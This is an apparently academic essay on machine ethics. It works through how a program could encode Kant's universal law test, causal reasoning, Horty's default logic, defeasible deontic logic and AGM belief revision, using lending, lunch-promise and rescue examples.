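None of the eight principles is the universal law test. Rule utilitarianism comes closest, and the paper introduces it with a quotation from the philosopher John Hospers, who judged an act by "the consequences of its universalization". But instead of simulating a world in which everyone follows the rule, the program adds up the scores of the actions on the doctor's list that fall under it, and permits them all if the total is not negative. In 2017 all three treatments fall under one rule about uncertain cures, so the total is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20 and all three pass.

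The 2018 version of the dilemma classifies the treatments differently. Alpha, which nobody has tested on animals, falls under a rule against supporting animal experiments, while Beta and Gamma fall under a rule that allows only clinically tested drugs. Alpha's total is −5 and the program forbids it, although the numbers of patients it cures and kills have not changed. As with Karli's murder, the verdict depends on the general description the programmer chooses for the act.

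To add Kant's test, a designer would mainly have to change the model of the right. The engines that run events and trace causes could stay as they are, and the test wouldn't need the model of the good. The new principle could be a single rule:

impermissible(A) ← aim(A, E), causes(one, A, E), not causes(all, A, E)

In the simulation "one," only the agent acts on the maxim, and in "all," everyone with the same purpose does. The rule forbids an action that achieves its aim in "one" but not in "all." This is Korsgaard's practical reading, and comparing the two simulations ensures that the action's failure in "all" results from universalization.

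The action model would also need different inputs. In both papers, each simulation contains one agent, who acts once at time 0. Berreby and colleagues leave systems with several agents for future work. The second simulation needs many agents who act at different times, as well as facts about how lenders respond.

### Three months of universal lying

Suppose twenty people need money in month 0, and Karli needs some in month 3. As before, lenders lose money once more than about 9.1% of borrowers default, so they can tolerate one default in twenty (5%) but not two (10%). Four more rules describe lending:

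4. initiates(promise(X), believed(X), T) ← not holds(wary, T)
5. occurs(lend(X), T) ← occurs(promise(X), T−1), holds(believed(X), T)
6. occurs(discover, T) ← occurs(lend(X), T−1) for at least two borrowers X who do not mean to repay
7. "discover" terminates believed(X) for every X, and initiates wary

A promise makes a lender believe the borrower unless the lender is already wary. Lenders who believe a promise lend the next month, and the loans fall due a month later. If two or more borrowers default at the same time, lenders notice, stop believing anyone and become wary. In the universal simulation, no borrower intends to repay.

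| Month | What lenders believe | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has promised anything, and lenders are not wary | The twenty make false promises |
| 1 | They believe all twenty | They lend to all twenty |
| 2 | They still believe all twenty, by the inertia rule | The loans fall due, nobody repays, and lenders discover the lies |
| 3 | They believe nobody and are wary | Karli makes a false promise |

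Lenders are wary in month 3, so rule 4 does not apply and Karli's promise does not lead anyone to believe her. Jan does not lend in month 4.

In the other simulation the twenty borrowers are honest and only Karli lies. Nobody defaults in month 2, so lenders never become wary. Jan believes Karli and lends her the money in month 4. Karli's promise therefore causes the loan in this simulation but not in the universal one, and the new rule forbids the promise.

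Honest borrowing passes, even if one of the twenty is a liar, because a single default does not make lenders wary.

The wary fluent is necessary because, if discovery only ended lenders' existing beliefs, Karli's new promise would start a fresh belief and her lie would work. No event in the program ends wariness, so the inertia rule carries it forward forever, and a longer run would not change the result. A designer who thinks that lenders eventually forgive would have to add an event that ends wariness, and lending might then recover.

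The result also depends on when Karli asks. If she had lied in month 0, she would have got her money, which is why Rawls's perpetuity condition requires a late month. If she asked in month 2, her promise would initiate Jan's belief at the same time as the discovery terminated everyone else's, so by rule 1 Jan would believe her in month 3 and lend. Berreby and colleagues dealt with a similar clash in 2018, in a case where two patients could receive the same liver, by requiring the designer to state which of two incompatible events takes priority.

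Even in this small example, the designer has to supply the threshold of two defaults, the monthly timing and the wariness.

The new rule also contains a "not". The machine forbids Karli's promise because it cannot derive that the promise causes a loan in the universal simulation. A missing fact can therefore make the machine too strict, as it can with default rules.

### Which event caused the loan

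The new rule depends on what counts as a cause. Berreby and colleagues (2018) use a standard example to explain why a but-for test like Bentzen and Lindner's isn't enough. Suzy throws a stone and breaks a bottle. If she hadn't, Billy would have thrown his stone and broken it. Because the bottle would have broken anyway, the but-for test does not count Suzy's throw as a cause, which is a problem for anyone who wants to hold her responsible.

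Suppose that Karli, like Suzy, has a backup. She has a rich aunt who would give her the travel money if Jan refused, and her aim is simply to have the money. She would have it with or without the lying promise, so the promise is not a but-for cause of her having it in either simulation. The new rule forbids an action only if it works when one person does it, so a machine using the but-for test would permit the lie.

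Berreby and colleagues' causal chains avoid this. When only Karli lies, her promise initiates Jan's belief, the belief leads to the loan, and the loan gives her the money, whatever her aunt would have done. In the universal simulation her aunt pays, so Karli has the money, but not because of the lie. The rule then correctly forbids the promise.

The 2018 paper also adds *prevention*, which the earlier causal rules do not cover. An event prevents another if it removes one of the other's preconditions (directly or through a chain), the remaining preconditions hold at some later time, and the other event never happens. The researchers apply this definition to a version of the trolley problem in which a train is heading for five people. Pushing one person off a bridge stops the train, while switching the tracks kills two people on a side track.

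Act utilitarianism favors the push because it kills fewer people. The doctrine of double effect permits only the switch, because the push uses one person's death to save the five. The ban on killing forbids both the switch and the push.

Inertia and termination would also simplify Olson's proof about murder. He had to state that murdering a rival secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer. In the event calculus, Karli gets the job after killing Jan, and by the inertia rule she keeps it until some event ends it. The designer needs to add only that dead people do not hold jobs, so Karli loses hers if a rival kills her. The designer still has to decide how long a job must last to count as secure.

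Omissions are harder to represent, because an ordinary record of events would not show a borrower's failure to repay or a person's failure to help others. The 2018 article describes a companion paper by Berreby and colleagues from the same year, on event-based and scenario-based causality, which extends the record to include actions that an agent chooses not to perform. The companion paper also offers causal engines that take account of what would have happened otherwise. These additions would help with Kant's example of the man who refuses to help others, because his maxim is entirely about omissions.

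The 2025 program by Icard and colleagues, from the same line of work, takes the ban on lying as given. To derive the ban, a program would have to simulate everyone in Pablo's position lying and the Falangists believing them less and less, as the lending example does for Karli.

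## Default logic of reasons and defeasible deontic logic

A machine that had derived duties to keep promises and to help people would still need a way to handle cases where Karli cannot do both. Suppose she has promised to meet Jan for lunch, and on the way she sees a child drowning in a canal. If she stops to save the child, she will miss lunch. Nearly everyone would say that she ought to save the child and that the rule about promises is still a good rule. Two logics reach this verdict. One is the American philosopher John Horty's default logic of reasons, and the other is defeasible deontic logic, which adds obligations to a logic that Donald Nute developed in the 1980s.

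### Reasons as default rules

In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) argue that the common picture of reasons as weights on a scale does not fit cases in which one reason affects another. They grant that it fits their version of the lunch story, in which a friend named Max is in the canal, since the reason for the rescue is the heavier one. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) instead treats a reason as the premise of a default rule. The fact that a child is drowning is a reason to attempt a rescue because a default rule leads from one to the other.

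A default theory has three parts: a set W of facts, a set D of default rules, and a priority order on the rules, where d1 < d2 means that d2 is stronger. For Karli:

- W contains *promised*, *drowning* and ¬(*lunch* ∧ *rescue*), the fact that she cannot do both.
- d1: *promised* ⇒ *lunch*
- d2: *drowning* ⇒ *rescue*
- d1 < d2

A *scenario* is any set of the default rules, and serves as a guess about which ones Karli should follow. Three definitions apply to each guess S:

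- *Triggered* defaults are those whose premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
- *Conflicted* defaults are those whose conclusion contradicts the facts together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
- *Defeated* defaults are those for which there is a stronger triggered default whose conclusion, given the facts, rules theirs out.

A default is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. (Horty adds a condition to stop rules from triggering one another in a circle, which makes no difference here.)

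| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| { } | d1, d2 | none | d1 | d2 | no |
| {d1} | d1, d2 | d2 | d1 | none | no |
| {d2} | d1, d2 | d1 | d1 | d2 | yes |
| {d1, d2} | d1, d2 | d1, d2 | d1 | none | no |

The only proper scenario is {d2}. An *extension* contains everything that follows from the facts and the conclusions of a proper scenario, and Horty defines what an agent ought to do by what the extensions contain. Karli therefore ought to rescue the child and ought not to go to lunch. Taken literally, the definition also implies that the child ought to be drowning, because the extension contains the facts. A designer would therefore have to limit the definition to actions still open to Karli.

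If we delete the priority, {d1} and {d2} are both proper and there are two extensions. Thomason (2012) explains in his review of the book, *Reasons as Defaults*, that Horty offers two definitions of "ought" for such cases. Under the first, Karli ought to do whatever *some* extension contains, so she ought to go to lunch and also ought to rescue the child. Under the second, she ought to do only what *every* extension contains, so she ought to do one or the other but is not required to do either in particular. Thomason reports that Horty considers both definitions defensible and finds the usual philosophical arguments against moral conflicts unconvincing.

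### Deriving priorities and excluding reasons

A fixed priority of rescues over lunches would sometimes give the wrong answer. Jan might be diabetic and waiting at the restaurant for insulin that Karli promised to bring, while the "rescue" is a matter of fishing a child's boot out of the canal. Horty's book and an earlier article, *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), therefore let the machine derive priorities with default rules of their own. The designer gives each default a name and adds statements of the form "d1 ≺ d2" to the language:

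- d3: the child's life depends on the rescue ⇒ d1 ≺ d2
- d4: Jan's life depends on the lunch ⇒ d2 ≺ d1

The machine now guesses a scenario that includes conclusions about priority, and checks whether the scenario is proper given the priorities it implies. If only the child is in danger, the machine derives d1 ≺ d2 and concludes that Karli ought to attempt the rescue. If both lives are in danger, d3 and d4 conflict, and the machine needs a further rule to rank them. Lawyers reason this way when they hold that a later statute overrides an earlier one but a constitution overrides both. Because the chain of rules about rules has to stop somewhere, the designer must supply the last rule.

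A reason can also stop counting without being outweighed by a stronger one. In Nair and Horty's example, Eric reports that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael then reports that Eric is bad at telling birds from other things. Rachael has given no reason to think that Tweety is not a bird, but Eric's report no longer counts. Philosophers say that she has *undercut* his report, whereas a more reliable witness who denied it would have *rebutted* it. Horty represents undercutting with statements of the form Out(d1), which prevent d1 from being triggered. He treats *exclusionary reasons*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's term for reasons to disregard other reasons, in the same way.

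If Jan phones to release Karli from her promise, the machine derives Out(d1), and Karli has no reason left to go to lunch except that she likes Jan's company. When Karli sees the child in the canal, the promise is still a reason to go, but a stronger reason outweighs it.

Exclusion suits Kant better than priority in one respect. Karli's need for travel money is a reason to make a false promise, and a designer could rank a rule against false promises above it. But a priority that the machine derives can change with the circumstances, so an urgent enough need might reverse the ranking. If the designer excludes the need for money as a reason for deceit, its urgency makes no difference.

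Exclusion also makes caution harder to define. Suppose a weak default lets the machine infer from office gossip that Jan has canceled. A cautious designer might tell the machine to ignore defaults this weak, but then nothing excludes d1, and the machine concludes that Karli must go. Thomason describes the general paradox that a reasoner who refuses to use weak defaults may have to accept conclusions that a less cautious one would reject.

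### Whether exceptions make principles idle

Jonathan Dancy, who gave the example of pain inflicted as a statutory punishment, thinks that the moral significance of a situation's features changes from case to case. A promise usually gives a person a reason to act, but a promise to help with a burglary may give none, and a promise extorted by a bully may even be a reason to refuse. Dancy concludes that moral judgment does not depend on general principles, a view called *particularism*. He argues that a principle about promises would be useless, since we would have to examine each case anyway to find out whether the principle applies. If particularism is right, a designer who writes down d1 has made a mistake, whichever logic they use.

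Horty accepts Dancy's observation but not his conclusion. In Horty's logic, d1 is a general rule, and a promise counts as a reason only in situations that trigger d1. Jan's phone call excludes d1, so the promise was a reason at noon but is not one at one o'clock. The significance of the promise has changed with the context, as Dancy says, but a set of general rules determined the change. Dancy's argument depends on the claim that no set of rules could do this, and the example shows that claim is false.

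The charge that d1 is idle has a similar answer. It would be correct if the machine had to recognize each exclusion separately, without a rule. But "the promisee has released the promisor" is a general ground for exclusion, which applies to promises about lunch, loans and burglaries. The machine's conclusions therefore depend on both the rules about promises and the rules about exceptions.

Horty's reply shows that principles are compatible with Dancy's observation, but it doesn't show that anyone has a complete list of principles. New cases will keep having features that no rule mentions, as in Tsu's case of the man who promised to wear yellow shoelaces. According to Thomason, Horty argues for a more moderate view than Dancy's, on which people may revise their rules as they meet such cases.

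Particularists have also tried to make room for defaults. They can hold that promises are normally reasons and that only exceptions need explaining. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that this appeal to defaults cannot specifically support particularism. "Normally" here does not refer to frequency, so the claim does not imply that most promises are reasons. Statistics about promises therefore do not settle what belongs in a machine's d1. The rule that promises normally give reasons could still be correct in a town where gangsters extorted most of the promises.

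### Defeasible deontic logic

Nute's defeasible logic avoids guessing scenarios. A theory consists of facts F, rules R and a superiority relation >, where r1 > r2 means that r1 overrules r2 if both apply. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* distinguishes three kinds of rule by their arrows:

- *Strict rules* (→) have no exceptions, such as "whoever is at the bottom of a canal is not at a restaurant".
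- *Defeasible rules* (⇒) work like default rules.
- *Defeaters* (⇝) can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.

Guido Governatori and colleagues, among others, have extended this logic with operators for obligation and permission, written O and P in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012).

A proof is a sequence of statements with tags, as *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) sets out. The tag +Δ means that a statement follows from facts and strict rules alone, and −Δ that the proof has shown that it does not. The tag +∂ means that a statement follows defeasibly, and −∂ that the proof has shown that it does not. A statement q with the tag +Δ automatically gets +∂. Otherwise q gets +∂ if it passes three checks:

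1. Some strict or defeasible rule for q applies, meaning that all its premises have the tag +∂.
2. The opposite, ¬q, has the tag −Δ.
3. Every rule for ¬q, including defeaters, either has a premise with the tag −∂, and so does not apply, or is inferior to some rule for q that does apply.

The logic compares only rules with opposite conclusions. "Go to lunch" and "rescue the child" are not opposites, so the designer has to write rules that tell the machine what follows when Karli cannot do both. The facts are *promised*, *drowning* and *clash*, and the rules are:

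- r1: *promised* ⇒ O *lunch*
- r2: *drowning* ⇒ O *rescue*
- r3: *drowning*, *clash* ⇒ O ¬*lunch*
- r4: *promised*, *clash* ⇒ O ¬*rescue*
- r2 > r4 and r3 > r1

The proof takes four steps.

1. The three facts get +Δ, and therefore +∂.
2. Rule r2 applies and supports the rescue. There are no strict rules, so nothing establishes the opposite strictly. The only opposing rule is r4, and r2 is superior to it. "Karli ought to rescue the child" gets +∂.
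3. Rule r3 applies and supports missing lunch. The only opposing rule is r1, and r3 is superior to it. "Karli ought not to go to lunch" gets +∂.
4. Rule r1 supports lunch, but r3 applies and r1 is not superior to it. "Karli ought to go to lunch" gets −∂.

The defeater r5, *weak swimmer* ⇝ O ¬*rescue*, could represent that Karli can barely swim. If r2 is not superior to r5, the machine derives neither a duty to rescue the child nor a duty to stay out of the water. But r3 still applies, so the machine concludes that Karli must miss lunch even though she has no duty to do anything else instead. The designer can fix this by replacing the premise *drowning* in r3 with "O *rescue*". This change is unnecessary in Horty's logic, because excluding d2 leaves {d1} as the only proper scenario and the duty to go to lunch returns.

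*Stable Normative Explanations* uses defeasible logic to study explanations that still support a verdict when someone adds further facts. Karli's promise explains a duty to go to lunch only until the machine receives the facts about the child. The facts *drowning* and *clash* together explain her duty not to go, and under rules r1 to r5 no further fact can overturn that explanation. Stable explanations would be useful to a machine with incomplete information, though their stability covers only facts that the rules mention.

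### Comparing the verdicts and the cost

| | Horty, if conflicts are allowed | Horty, if conflicts are not allowed | Defeasible deontic logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue ranked above lunch | She ought to rescue the child and miss lunch | The same | The same |
| No ranking | She ought to go to lunch, and she ought to rescue the child | She ought to do one or the other | She has neither duty |
| Search for a verdict | Guess sets of rules and check each | The same | Apply the rules and tag the conclusions |

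The logics differ only when the designer has not supplied a ranking. In that case, r1 and r3 block each other in defeasible deontic logic, as do r2 and r4, and the machine derives no obligation. A machine that permitted whatever it could not show to be forbidden would then let Karli both ignore the child and skip lunch. Such a permission is *weak*. A *strong* permission requires a rule that grants it, and a designer worried about missing rankings could let the machine act only on strong permissions.

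Defeasible logic takes much less computation than Horty's default logic. It can compute all the conclusions of a propositional theory in time proportional to the theory's size. Under Horty's definitions, twenty defaults give 1,048,576 possible scenarios, and checking one involves testing whether sets of formulas are consistent, which no known method does quickly in every case. A clever solver would not try every scenario, but the worst cases would remain hard.

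Defeasible logic needs little computation partly because of what it cannot express. Its conclusions are single statements or their negations, so it cannot conclude that Karli ought to do one thing *or* another. A rule with variables also stands for all its instances, so the rule that anyone who has promised anyone lunch ought to go stands for about a million rules in a town of a thousand people.

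### Separating conclusions about facts from conclusions about duties

Horty uses the same kind of default for "birds fly" and "people who promise lunch ought to go". Nair and Horty call the first kind of reason epistemic and the second practical, and they leave open whether one is a special case of the other. The difference matters for a machine, which should not infer facts about the world from what Karli ought to do.

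Suppose that the clash between lunch and rescue is not a known fact but only a likely one. The restaurant is some way off, and people who stop at the canal usually arrive too late. The designer removes ¬(*lunch* ∧ *rescue*) from W and adds a default:

d3: *restaurant far away* ⇒ ¬(*lunch* ∧ *rescue*)

Under the definitions above, {d1, d2} is now a proper scenario. It supports going to lunch and rescuing the child, which together contradict d3, so the machine infers that Karli can do both because she ought to. The scenarios {d1, d3}, in which she goes to lunch and leaves the child, and {d2, d3} are also proper. The priority of d2 over d1 has no effect, because the rescue rules out lunch only in combination with d3, and the definition of defeat ignores d3. Thomason calls these early definitions provisional, and Horty returns to their problems later in the book. Nair and Horty use a similar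 case to argue against the picture of reasons as weights on a scale. They say the agent must first decide whether two actions are compatible, and only then which one to perform.

The defeasible logic rules above already follow this order if the designer derives *clash* from facts alone, because no rule about duties has a conclusion about distance. A designer using Horty's logic could run it twice, first with factual defaults and then with practical ones, adding the results of the first run to W before the second.

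Parent (2026) builds the separation into the logic. He starts from a standard account of conditional obligation, on which Karli ought to do B in circumstances A if she does B in the best of the possible worlds where A holds. In response to a concern of Horty's, he adds a layer that lets a machine withdraw a derived obligation when conflicting information arrives. He ranks possible worlds separately by how ideal and how normal they are. A world in which everybody keeps every promise ranks high for ideality but not for normality.

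He also considers conditions that such a logic should meet. One is that adding irrelevant facts should not remove an obligation, so rain does not cancel Karli's duty to go to lunch. Another, which logicians call *no-drowning*, is that an exception to one rule should not cancel unrelated rules, so Karli's excuse for missing lunch does not cancel her debt to Jan.

The normality and ideality rankings formalize the difference between defeasible facts and defeasible duties. A Kantian machine could use the normality ranking to predict what lenders would do in a universalized world. It would need the ideality ranking only if it also accepted duties with exceptions. Parent's framework, like Horty's, takes the basic obligations as given.

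### Kant's grounds of obligation

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:224), Kant argues that a collision of duties is inconceivable because two opposed actions cannot both be necessary. But he adds that a person may have two *grounds* of obligation, one of which is not sufficient to put him under a duty. When grounds conflict, Kant writes, the stronger ground prevails, and he denies that this is a stronger duty defeating a weaker one.

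This is close to Horty's logic. A triggered default would represent a ground, a binding default a duty, and the priority order the strength of the grounds. Karli's promise gives her a ground for going to lunch but no duty to go, so she violates no duty by saving the child. A Kantian designer would have to use the definition of "ought" that requires every extension to agree and reject the one that allows conflicts.

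Kant's distinction also has a logical advantage, as an example from Nair and Horty shows. Suppose that Karli ought to meet Jan and also ought not to meet her. If people ought to do whatever follows from what they ought to do, Karli ought to meet Jan or throw her into the canal. This is consistent with not meeting Jan, and it seems that consistent obligations can be combined, so Karli ought to do one or the other without meeting Jan. She therefore ought to throw Jan into the canal. To avoid this conclusion, anyone who allows conflicting duties has to give up one of these two plausible principles, while Kant can keep both.

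The same problem returns if the two steps also hold for grounds, since grounds do conflict. Nair (2015), in *Conflicting reasons, unconflicting ‘ought’s*, argues that conflicts between reasons are a difficulty for the popular view that reasons explain what we ought to do. Horty's logic avoids the problem because it never derives one reason from another. For example, a person with $15 who has promised $5 each to a friend and a charity ought not to spend $7 on a movie. This follows from the two promises and the arithmetic, without a separate reason against the movie.

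Horty's logic does not match Kant's passage perfectly. Kant speaks of two grounds in a rule that a person prescribes to himself, which suggests a single principle that takes both the promise and the child into account. In Horty's logic each ground has its own rule, and the priority between the rules comes from outside them. Kant also does not explain in this passage what makes one ground stronger than another.

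Ross's prima facie duties seem to fit defaults better. They include keeping promises and helping others, and Ross did not derive them from a single principle. A person's actual duty is whichever one is most pressing in the circumstances. Ross thought that a person should break a trivial promise to prevent a serious accident, and should then make it up to the promisee. Horty's triggered defaults behave like prima facie duties. Ross gave no fixed ranking of the duties, and Horty's derived priorities also allow the ranking to vary from case to case.

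Kant, however, held that some duties have no exceptions. If a designer writes the duty not to lie as a default, a stronger default can defeat it. In Ganascia's program, Constant's exception for people who do not deserve the truth defeats it. To follow Kant's essay on lying, the designer would have to make the rule strict. The logic would then handle only conflicts between defeasible grounds, such as a promise to meet for lunch and a call for help.

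So the objection is right about what the logic represents, but it doesn't show that a Kantian can't use it. Kant and Ross agree that considerations can conflict without producing conflicting duties. They disagree about where the considerations come from and whether all of them can be overridden. A default theory doesn't specify where considerations come from, and a designer can decide which ones can be overridden by choosing which rules are strict.

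### The source of the rules and priorities

Neither logic gives the designer a basis for including "promised ⇒ lunch" in the theory and excluding "promised ⇒ dance". Nair and Horty say that a logic of reasons need not consider which reasons actually hold, just as ordinary logic need not consider which premises are true. Learning defaults from examples does not solve the problem because, as Thomason points out, nobody has a good account of when a case refutes a default and when it is only an exception. If Karli meets ten people who broke their lunch dates without regret, she might have found ten exceptions to a good rule, or evidence that her town has a different custom.

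The priorities also need a source. Preferring the more specific rule does not help Karli, because the rule about rescuing a drowning child is no more specific than the rule about keeping a lunch date.

Even a correct ranking may not settle what to do. Hansen writes that existing approaches do not satisfactorily resolve the "order puzzle", which arises when rules with priorities are also conditional. Suppose that Karli is going to a party. An acquaintance asks her to have a drink there, a friend asks her to drive people to the party and home, and her mother tells her not to drive if she drinks. Her mother's rule is the strongest and the acquaintance's the weakest:

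- d1: *party* ⇒ *drink*
- d2: *party* ⇒ *drive*
- d3: *drink* ⇒ ¬*drive*
- d1 < d2 < d3

The only proper scenario is {d1, d3}, in which Karli drinks and refuses to drive. She obliges an acquaintance and disobeys her friend, who matters more. Driving without drinking seems better, because she would then comply with her mother and her friend and disappoint only the acquaintance. But d1 is triggered and no stronger rule opposes drinking itself, so she drinks, and her mother's rule then defeats her friend's. Defeasible logic gives the same answer from the same three rules. This puzzle would arise for a machine with Kantian grounds whenever acting on a weak ground would activate a strong one.

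One Kantian tradition ranks perfect duties above imperfect ones. If this ranking applies to every promise, it gives the wrong answer here, because keeping a promise is a perfect duty and helping others is an imperfect one, so Karli would have to go to lunch. Another Kantian ranking, Wright's, puts legal duties (*duties of right*) above ethical ones. She uses it to explain why nobody may push a man off a footbridge to save five people from a trolley. The man has a legal right not to be killed, while the duty to save the five is ethical.

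Wright's ranking does not lead to the same mistake in the lunch case. A promise creates a duty of right only if it meets the legal criteria for a contract, and an invitation to lunch normally does not. Both of Karli's duties are therefore ethical, and the ranking puts neither first. The rescue would come first if the law where she lives required passersby to help, as Wright notes that Minnesota law requires assistance at the scene of an accident. But if there were no such law and Karli had signed a contract to deliver a cake to Jan by noon, the priority of right, taken literally, would require her to deliver the cake rather than rescue the child, unless contract law excused her.

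### Testing a maxim that contains the exception

The universal law test might supply a priority directly, and Kant's remark about two grounds in one rule suggests how. The machine would test a single maxim that states whether keeping a promise or rescuing someone takes priority when the two conflict, instead of testing a separate maxim for each.

A first attempt might be "I will break my promise to meet Jan in order to save a child". Everyone could act on this maxim and the children would still be saved. But "I will break my promise to meet Jan in order to go swimming" passes just as easily on the practical reading, because people can swim whether or not anyone believes promises. The test has nothing to work on, since the agent no longer needs the promise. The maxim has to include the making of the promise, when the agent still wants something from it:

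- *Rescue exception*: I will promise to meet people for lunch so that they keep the time free, and break the promise only to save a life.
- *Pleasure exception*: I will promise to meet people for lunch so that they keep the time free, and break the promise whenever something more enjoyable comes up.

If everyone acts on the rescue exception and everyone knows it, Jan still keeps the hour free, because people on their way to lunch seldom come across someone drowning. The promise achieves its purpose, so the maxim passes. If everyone acts on the pleasure exception, Jan knows that Karli will come only if nothing better turns up, so she makes other plans. The promise no longer achieves its purpose, so the maxim fails. The test therefore separates a justified exception from a selfish one using only factual premises about how people respond to unreliable promises.

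But this shows only that Karli *may* put the rescue first. To show that she must, the machine also has to test the reverse maxim, "I will help people in danger unless somebody is expecting me for lunch". This maxim produces no contradiction in conception. It also doesn't clearly produce the kind of contradiction in the will that Olson's program looks for, because people without lunch dates would still rescue others, and Karli might never need help from anyone else. Rawls's version of the test gives a clearer result. Someone who did not know her place in the imagined world, and who cared about true human needs, would choose a world where people miss lunch to save lives over one where they don't.

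In general, when two grounds A and B conflict, the machine would test a maxim that puts A first and a maxim that puts B first.

| A first | B first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | A has priority |
| fails | passes | B has priority |
| passes | passes | No priority, and the agent may choose |
| fails | fails | No verdict until somebody describes the maxims differently |

The last row is awkward because, if Kant is right that duties cannot conflict, some description must avoid it, but the test doesn't provide one. The third row might cover a case where Karli has mistakenly made two lunch dates for the same hour, and it matches Horty's result that she ought to keep one or the other.

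The verdicts depend on how broadly the designer writes the maxims. If the priority is "helping comes before promises", the machine must test a maxim of breaking promises whenever anyone needs any kind of help. Someone always needs minor help, such as with a suitcase, so promises would be nearly worthless and the maxim fails. A priority for saving lives passes, as we saw. This agrees with Horty's view that priorities should depend on the circumstances. In his notation, the test would justify the rule "a life depends on the rescue ⇒ d1 ≺ d2" but not the bare statement d1 < d2. A maxim that is too narrow makes the test too lenient, as with Karli's cousin in Reykjavik.

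## Storing accepted maxims and revising them

A machine that runs the universal law test on one maxim at a time keeps no record of the maxims it has accepted. It could accept Karli's maxim of keeping every secret she is told, and later accept another that sometimes requires her to reveal a secret. To prevent this, a designer could have the machine store the maxims it accepts and check each new one against them.

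### Testing a candidate with the maxims already accepted

This is the idea behind the coherency view, in which Powers compares ethical deliberation to belief revision, claiming only that the two follow a similar logic. A person with many beliefs and a machine with many maxims both have to decide what to do when a new one doesn't fit with the rest.

In the simplest version of the design, the machine provisionally adds a candidate maxim to the maxims and facts it has already stored, then looks for a contradiction. If it finds none, it keeps the maxim. Otherwise, it either rejects the maxim or changes what it has stored.

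Storing accepted maxims can reveal problems that separate tests miss. In the lending example, ten groups of borrowers each had a narrow maxim of lying to get a loan, and each maxim passed when tested alone. If the machine universalizes each candidate together with the maxims it has already accepted, each one adds 0.98 percentage points to the 2% of borrowers who already default. After seven maxims the rate is 8.86%, below the 9.1% or so at which lending stops. An eighth would raise the rate to 9.84%, so the machine rejects it. The machine therefore allows seven groups to lie and forbids three, although the groups differ only in the order in which their maxims were tested.

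A conflict with the store also does not show that a maxim is wrong. Suppose Karli has adopted the maxim of spending every August in Paris to relax, and now considers spending every August by the sea. She cannot act on both maxims, but there is nothing wrong with the new one. Rejecting it has moral weight only if the stored maxim expresses a duty, and passing the universal law test shows only that a maxim is permissible. The designer therefore has to mark which stored maxims are duties and which are plans that Karli may drop.

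When the store is empty, the first maxim has nothing to contradict. If the first candidate is "I will make false promises when I need money", the machine accepts it unless some background fact rules it out. The machine may then reject the maxim of promising only what one means to do. A designer could avoid this by starting with a few maxims, such as the "subsidiary maxims" that Powers suggested in 2005, but the designer would then be deciding the first moral questions for the machine. A better solution is to make every candidate pass the universal law test before the machine compares it with the store, so that the first maxim faces the same test as every later one.

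### Expansion, contraction and revision

In 1985 the legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and the logician David Makinson published the theory on which most later work on belief revision builds, known as AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had studied what remains of a legal code when a legislature repeals something that follows from several of its provisions together, and the theory grew partly out of that question.

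In AGM, a *belief set* K contains all the sentences someone accepts and everything that follows from them. There are three ways to change it:

- *Expansion*, written K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, without checking for contradictions.
- *Contraction*, written K ÷ p, removes enough sentences that p no longer follows.
- *Revision*, written K ∗ p, adds p and gives up other sentences where necessary to keep the result consistent.

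The *Levi identity*, named after the American philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of the other two:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept p, we give up whatever implies that p is false, and then add p. Suppose Karli believes that Jan is at home and that nobody can be in two places at once, and then sees Jan at the canal. Her old beliefs imply that Jan is not at the canal, so she has to give up one of them. Logic doesn't determine which, but she will obviously give up the belief that Jan is at home.

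AGM represents this preference as *epistemic entrenchment*, an ordering of the sentences in K by how reluctant the person is to give them up. The ordering must respect logic. For example, if p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can give up q while keeping p. Beyond such conditions, the theory does not determine which sentences should rank high.

Six basic postulates state what every revision must satisfy.

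| Postulate | What it requires | For a store of maxims |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p contains everything that follows from it | A program has to keep a finite list and work out consequences when it needs them |
| Success | K ∗ p contains p | The machine could never refuse a maxim |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p contains nothing that does not follow from K and p together | New maxims don't bring in unrelated ones |
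| Vacuity | If K does not contain ¬p, K ∗ p is simply K + p | Any maxim that conflicts with nothing gets in |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent unless p contradicts itself | The machine never keeps duties that contradict its facts |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision | Rewording a maxim makes no difference, though redescribing the act still might |

Two further postulates cover revision by a conjunction. Roughly, if q is still possible after revising by p, then revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then simply adding q.

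### A confidence that reveals a danger

Suppose Karli has stored two duties, "keep every confidence" and "warn anyone in danger". Jan has just sold their friend Max a car with failing brakes, and she tells Karli this in confidence. Karli cannot keep Jan's secret and also warn Max.

We can write the duties as sentences about pieces of information x, with O for "Karli ought to":

- m1: ∀x (Confided(x) → O ¬Tell(x))
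- m2: ∀x (Danger(x) → O Tell(x))
- D: ∀x ¬(O Tell(x) ∧ O ¬Tell(x))

D is Kant's claim that duties cannot collide. The three sentences are consistent, but together they imply that no confidence ever reveals a danger. Karli's store therefore already contained a false prediction about what people would tell her, although neither duty mentions it. When Jan confides in her, the machine has to accept a fact that contradicts this prediction:

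f: Confided(brakes) ∧ Danger(brakes)

By the Levi identity, the machine first contracts the store so that it no longer implies ¬f, and then adds f. The contraction requires weakening m1, m2 or D. If D is the most entrenched of the three, as Kant would want, the machine must weaken one of the duties, m1 or m2.

The machine need not delete the whole duty. Since m1 implies the narrower rule "keep every confidence that reveals no danger", the machine can give up m1 and retain that rule. Alchourrón described the same kind of repair for the child who has killed someone. As Wright reports, a court could limit either rule or state which one has priority. Karli's store allows similar repairs.

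| Repair | Rule about confidences | Rule about warnings | Jan's brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit confidences | Keep them unless they reveal a danger | Warn anyone in danger | Karli warns Max |
| Limit warnings | Keep every confidence | Warn people unless the information is confidential | Karli stays silent |
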